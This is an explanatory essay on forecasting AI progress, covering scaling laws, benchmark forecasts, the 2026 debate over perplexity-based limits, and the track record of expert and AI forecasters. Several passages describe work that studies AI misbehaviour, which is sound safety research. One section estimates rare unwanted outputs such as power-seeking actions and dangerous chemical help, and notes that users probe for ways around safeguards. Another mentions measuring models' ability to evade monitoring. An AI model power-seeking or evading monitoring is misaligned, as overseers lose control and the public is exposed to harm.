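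Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The formula fits these losses exactly with *a* = 2, *b* ≈ −0.097 and *c* = 1, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above 1 by a fifth. A run of a million units, 10,000 times the largest of the three, should reach a loss of 1 + 2 × 0.8⁶, or about 1.52.

The prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the third run had come out at 2.29 instead of 2.28, the same calculation would give about 1.61 for the large run, so the error would have grown eightfold. Developers guard against this by fitting more runs than the formula requires and by keeping the training method the same at every size.

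OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one such forecast. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own codebase, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate but did not report the size of the error.

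### From loss to task scores

A safety planner wants to know what the model will be able to do, and a loss of 1.52 doesn't tell them. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

−E[ln(pass rate)] = *αC*^(−*k*)

where E is the average over problems and *α* and *k* are positive constants. If a problem's pass rate is 10% at some level of compute, and *k* is such that the left side halves with each tenfold increase, the pass rate goes to 32%, 56% and then 75%.

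*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) gives the reasoning behind this formula. To produce a correct program, a model has to get every token in a sequence right, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each token. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses, and if every token's loss falls as a power of the model's size, so does the sum. This also explains why abilities can seem to appear suddenly even when the error rate falls steadily. A model with a 3% chance of error on each of 100 tokens writes the whole answer correctly about 5% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises that chance to 37%, and cutting it by another factor of three raises the chance to 72%.

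OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The predictions were good for five groups and too high for the easiest. Leaving out the hardest problems matters more than that error, because a pass rate that is nearly zero in every small model is very hard to estimate and so can't be extrapolated. Dangerous capabilities that only the newest models have are likely to present the same problem. Developers can measure somewhat lower pass rates by sampling answers until one passes, but this takes a lot of compute when a model succeeds once in a million attempts.

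Some trends also change direction. Earlier models had done worse as they grew on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can recognise that a bet was sensible even though it lost. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Later researchers found further problems with predicting scores from loss. On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the listed wrong answers as well as the right one. A better model may give more probability to both the right answer and a plausible wrong one, so its loss can fall without its score rising. Averages over dozens of benchmarks are easier to predict than individual scores, but they are less useful to someone worried about one skill.

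One response is to predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits the logarithm of accuracy to the budget and reports that this extrapolated better than earlier methods. Its simple formula holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to model parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so a developer who changes that ratio between the small runs and the large one may need another formula.

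Forecasts can also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest that used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most. For the models and benchmark tested, the forecasts were useful when some of the smaller models were within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Without those models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, was therefore a good result on a favourable set of problems, and developers can't count on forecasting that far on every benchmark.

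### Reinforcement learning, thinking time and tools

All of these forecasts are about pretraining. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this further training, so a good forecast of the pretrained model's exam results was nearly a forecast of the finished product's.

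Pretraining loss stopped being a reliable guide to a finished model's abilities when developers began to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through hard problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's measurements show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, so a forecast based on loss would have missed it.

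More computation at the time of use also weakens the link between a model's loss and its performance. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The model's loss is the same whether it makes one attempt or ten, so a developer has to forecast how much computation users will pay for as well as how good the model will be. Better tools have a similar effect, and how much they help can change from one generation of models to the next. This is probably why simple agents did so much better on SWE-bench Verified than Pimpale and colleagues had forecast.

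Loss still predicts much about the finished model if the forecaster also allows for improvements in later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 post, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using the pretrained model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The leading open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their progress happened without any improvement in perplexity.

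The 90% measures how well the formula fits models Ivanov already had, and errors on future models would probably be larger. The release date is also a proxy for everything developers learned about reinforcement learning, data and tools over those 18 months. A developer can predict better from its own small reinforcement-learning runs than from a calendar date, but it still has to assume that the next year's improvements will resemble the last year's.

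### Forecasting rare behaviours

Even after a model is finished, its developer has to predict what it will do in widespread use. Testers may try a few thousand requests before release, and users will send billions. A model that never gave dangerous chemical instructions during testing may still do so once in a million requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to estimate such risks. For each test request, they estimate the "elicitation probability", the probability that the request will produce the unwanted behaviour. This is much more informative than recording whether the behaviour happened. If the researchers are looking for one specific output, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even when the output is far too rare to show up in ordinary sampling.

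The researchers then look at the riskiest requests in the sample. They use extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The theory suggests that −ln *Q*(*n*) should fall as a power of *n*, where *Q*(*n*) is the highest elicitation probability among *n* requests. This relationship is a straight line on a chart of ln(−ln *Q*) against ln *n*. The researchers fit the line to the test sample and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

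For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one in 22,000 chance of producing the behaviour, so that −ln *Q* is 10, and suppose this number falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in requests:

| Number of requests | −ln *Q* | Chance for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 1 in 134 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.43 | 1 in 31 |

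A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour, but a million requests would include one that produces it about 3% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several behaviours, including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

Predicting how a model will behave across billions of requests from a few thousand test requests is a long extrapolation. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers. People trying to get around a model's safeguards violate this assumption, because they keep changing their requests until something works.

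### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the whole industry track perplexity, the measure of text prediction it had forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding the advance of AI, and that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the call for agreed limits on 30 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

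Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, these models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, so a modest improvement in prediction separated GPT-4 from a model that could do original research.

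Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast is unusual because it gives a precise level but no date or specific capability. The date depends on how fast log-perplexity falls. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take five to six months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. Nobody can yet say which capabilities would arrive at that level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale.

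Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The disagreement was about using it as the basis for a limit. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, the AECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

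| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

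These figures are strong evidence against ranking finished models by loss alone, but loss still has some use as a predictor. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which both lacked the reasoning training of o1 and o3, the model with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower loss and a much higher score. Loss seems to predict capability reasonably well among models with similar post-training, but badly when their post-training differs.

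Kaplan's second objection was that developers could move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would catch that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Even without such tricks, companies divide text into tokens differently and measure loss on their own private code, so Kaplan warned that outsiders can compare the slopes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve much of this by building a shared test set.

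The third objection was that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. By Ivanov's estimate, capping perplexity would cut the rate of progress by about half at most, if the pattern in open models also held for the leading closed ones. Ivanov is unsure that the pattern would hold once developers had no other way to improve their models. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods under the cap, then advance quickly when it was lifted. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits.

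Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan wants those to include a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are harder to forecast than pretraining loss because none has a scaling law with a comparable track record.

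## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Developers rarely publish their internal predictions before releasing a model, so outsiders can score very few of them. Public forecasts have a longer record. Since 2022, researchers have collected thousands of forecasts for specific dates from experts, superforecasters and volunteers, and many can now be compared with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

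Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts in one of these subjects. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions.

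Three of the AI questions were about benchmark scores. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group put on the result that occurred:

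| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models led to all four results, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' probabilities about 1 in 500.

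The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may partly reflect a general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of the field.

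Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. They did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favoured these algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

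The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, hoping to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust. The correlations were close to zero, and people who feared human extinction were about as accurate in the short run as people who dismissed the idea. The test was limited because few of the questions were closely related to extinction. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

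### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict AI progress by the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
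| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline that human experts set. Some of the starting scores come from OpenAI's o3 model and were added after the survey opened, so a few respondents worked from older, lower scores.

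The Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low and the SWE-bench forecast was 7 too high, but the errors are closer in size when measured in log-odds. Respondents expected about half the progress that occurred on Cybench and about twice the progress that occurred on SWE-bench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations to find out why the Cybench forecast was wrong. Some respondents had relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating its trend. Others were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, and wrongly expected developers to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny.

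Forecast horizon probably explains much of the difference in accuracy between AI Digest's survey and the 2022 tournament. Tournament participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed and had to predict as far as three years ahead, while survey respondents predicted one year ahead from scores they could see. Errors from a mistaken growth rate had about three times as long to build up in the tournament.

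The forecasters also differed. AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Such a group will look accurate in any year when AI advances quickly. The scoring methods differed as well. The tournament results show how much probability people gave to what happened, while Epoch AI's table shows only how far the median was from the result, so we can't use it to judge which group was better calibrated.

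Like the tournament, the survey gave no reason to prefer either side of the long-run argument. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Success in one year also did not guarantee success in the next. Ajeya Cotra came third in this survey, then made the forecasts for 2026 that within weeks proved much too low.

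The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. On dangerous capabilities, they correctly thought OpenAI would probably raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it also did.

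### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) draws on a wider range of people than AI Digest, whose respondents were volunteers from one part of the AI world. LEAP reported responses to its second survey from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the panel's questions are about events years away. The panel did not repeat a question from the original survey until its eighth, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well the panellists revise their views.

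Enough of the forecasts for the end of 2026 have already failed to show a pattern. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, reviewed them in October. As Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports, progress beat most of the forecasts with months to spare:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
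| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% METR time horizon | Most panellists: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist underestimated progress by more than Todd did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The superforecasters had also given lower forecasts on AI than the experts in 2022. They tend to expect the world to change slowly, which works well for many geopolitical questions but has now made their AI forecasts too low twice.

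Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This was a reasonable way to limit the likely error, but it meant those forecasts would be wrong whichever trend continued. Todd also underestimated how much progress a small rise in a very low benchmark score can represent. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that. One was for a six-hour METR time horizon, which was on track in October.

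Todd's forecast that the frontier companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, although Todd's stated range included lower figures. Most panellists expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual share as 5.7%. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in measuring how much people use AI at work.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit for this, particularly those who expected fast progress in the technology. But GDP and employment usually change slowly, and the "no change" algorithm from the 2022 tournament would have made the same prediction, so the result is little evidence of whether these forecasters could tell when a large effect was coming.

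### The mathematics surprise

The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. One question was when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The answer in 2023 was 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came 21 months after that survey.

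A median date of 2054 leaves room for an early success, so the Navier–Stokes result alone would have been weak evidence against the survey. But as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. One unlikely event can't explain so many solutions in so short a time.

People much closer to the technology made the same mistake. Todd, who had published a case for AGI by 2030, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, slightly below the 10% from the panel's median expert. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard problems with known solutions, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. A few people predicted the breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. The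 AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

The survey's forecasts had been well calibrated over seven years of steady progress, which gave no warning that its forecasters could miss a change by decades. When Asterisk published *Through a Glass Darkly*, the outcomes were known for 12 of the milestones that 352 experts had dated in the 2016 survey. Their predicted dates were too early for six and too late for six, and only one result fell outside their 90% confidence intervals.

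### The grading of AI 2027

Most forecasts cover one quantity at a time, but *AI 2027* includes many figures that people can check. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might advance until machines surpass human abilities. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave each figure a "pace of progress", where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a year's worth of events in the scenario took about 18 months in reality.

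That percentage depends heavily on how the graders combine the figures. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want one subject to dominate. A simple average of the 15 would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. One forecast had two possible grades because the 80% METR time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the scenario's published chart, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasting model behind it.

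As in AI Digest's survey, the scenario's forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for revenue. In the scenario, the best score on the benchmark rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the graders estimated the real gap between the top US companies at zero to two months.

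*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. Faster progress explains only part of the rise, because the update also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench scores had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted amount, so removing them would raise the average even if nothing else had changed. In the update, the scenario's worst miss was public concern about AI, which forecasters in AI Digest's survey had also overestimated. The scenario's prediction that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 had not come true either.

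The forecasters behind the scenario also underestimated some progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes new estimates in November that put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. A single figure for the overall pace can hide errors in both directions. In the same year, the scenario predicted faster change than occurred in benchmarks and public opinion, and slower change than occurred in revenue and the automation of research.

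### What company leaders predicted

Anthropic has made the most ambitious official forecast. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks. Anthropic gave no probability and no test of whether the forecast had come true.

In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a test of Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and most remote office work. The forecast would be false if AI systems were obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027. The post put the chance of the forecast coming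 true at about 6%, and interpreted Anthropic's statements as implying a chance of roughly 50%.

The deadline hasn't passed, but the post also worked backwards from it to earlier milestones. AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and automate their work completely by December. The available estimates of progress conflict. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made their coding four times as fast, which would put the company ahead of schedule. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and a co-author of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated in August that the real speedup was about twofold, which would put the company well behind.

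The sceptical forecast has had problems too, because it relied on a trend that underestimated progress. Redwood Research extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimates for Mythos reached both figures in May. A model with these time horizons is still a long way from automating AI research, so Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 may well be wrong. But anyone who gave that forecast a 6% chance because the trend was too slow should have raised their estimate when progress ran more than seven months ahead of the trend.

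Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true by September 2025, though it was complicated to decide. It also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of progress. AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers were adding to their projects, yet the engineers reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

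Todd concludes that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says that someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done quite well. This is one writer's summary of many loosely worded statements, and it doesn't fit all of them. For example, Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

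### Choosing which forecasts to score

Honest scoring can find that forecasts underestimated AI progress or overestimated it, depending on which forecasts are scored. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, checked 12 public predictions about 2025. Nine were too optimistic about AI, including those by Musk and Amodei. One said that AI would soon replace half of all white-collar jobs, and another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks came true.

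The reviewer warned that people who make memorable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. A panel avoids this problem because everyone answers the same questions, including people with nothing exciting to say. The public predictions were also often about AI replacing workers or surpassing humans in general, while the panel's questions that have come due are mostly about benchmarks and revenue. Todd wrote in October 2026, just after the results in mathematics, and a review a year earlier would have had fewer large misses to report.

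The best protection against selective reporting is to publish a complete list of predictions in advance and grade all of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This 48% hit rate doesn't show whether the report forecasts well, because it would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for long shots, and the report gave no probabilities.

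Asking forecasters for ranges can also reveal overconfidence, which a count of correct predictions would miss. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and later. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) points out that the answers to one question about programming contests were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the true value. Readers were overconfident on every question, and Carlini could see this two years before the results were in.

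### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts, usually with a scaffold that searches for information and combines several answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that took five minutes, read 212 sources and cost $8 to estimate the chance of halving the rate of respiratory infections by 2040. A team of human superforecasters might need weeks. If AI forecasters are as accurate as people, planners can ask many more questions and update the answers every day.

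The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting sites and more often need judgement about unusual events. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, retrieves recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI company's system had done before.

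"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the gap was small enough to be chance, not that the accuracy was equal. Equally accurate forecasters would show a gap as large as the one for Cassi's system about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system, the figure was 14%, which is stronger evidence of a real human lead. Still, the result came earlier than most people expected. Five months before, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel had expected AI to beat this baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

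Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the July result means. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human scores date from July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute compares the two using a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. Finally, some AI systems may be copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

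These objections are sound, although the company has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its own evidence is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, but the AI only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability at 100%, the market slightly over 90% and the AI slightly less. For a single event, the difference between 90% and 100% changes the Brier score by 0.01, which can't show who is the better forecaster.

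Metaculus has run tournaments that avoid the old baseline. In each one, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. The professionals can see and discuss one another's answers, which also addresses part of the objection about teamwork. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the AI team's probability and *h* is the human team's. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports an average of −1.25 over 99 questions by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer tournament, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

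The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of them finished above every AI system in the summer contest. But an AI system was leading another Metaculus contest on 20 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. These live contests deserve more weight than many earlier claims of parity, which relied on questions whose answers were already known when the AI made its forecast. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that live tests had not reliably reproduced those results.

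It is uncertain whether AI forecasters will go from matching people to being much better than them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't far outperform people on geopolitical questions, because such events involve a lot of chance and trained humans are already near the limit of what anyone can know. Astral Codex Ten expects the next year or two to show whether they are right, since the current trend would take AI well past the best humans by mid-2027.

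Most questions in these contests resolve within months and are about elections, prices and similar events. AI systems have done much worse at predicting scientific advances. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of four technical approaches would produce an advance, it was right 79% of the time. When it had to say whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Giving models more of the science available beforehand helped but did not close the gap.

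The models also predicted later dates than the actual ones, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. It predicted that one result about opioid drugs would come in November 2029, but researchers published it in December 2025. Human forecasters made a similar error on mathematics, but the design of the test probably exaggerates the models' error. Every event in the collection had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ran to August 2025, so its predictions for events after August 2025 could be only a few months too early but many years too late. A fair test of timing would also need to include advances that scientists expected but did not achieve. The researchers mostly tested models without the scaffolds that the best systems in the Metaculus tournaments use, so systems with scaffolds may do better on the same questions.

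## Jumps and changes in the rate of progress

Many forecasts for 2026 failed because new models were far better than the trend implied. A forecaster who sees such a result must decide whether and how to redraw the trend line. A jump is a result well ahead of the earlier trend, and it calls for moving the line up while keeping its slope. A change of rate is a lasting change in the slope. Sometimes the line needs no change, because the test was flawed or because people had not been following the trend.

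### Measuring a jump in months

To express a jump in months, a forecaster takes the model's score, subtracts the score that the trend predicted for its release date, and divides by the slope:

jump = (actual score − predicted score) / slope of the trend

On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, the AECI, the company's best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so Mythos came about five months earlier than the trend predicted. For METR time horizons, the distance above the trend is measured in doublings. A model that reaches eight hours when the trend predicted four is one doubling ahead, which is four months if the doubling time is four months and seven months if it is seven.

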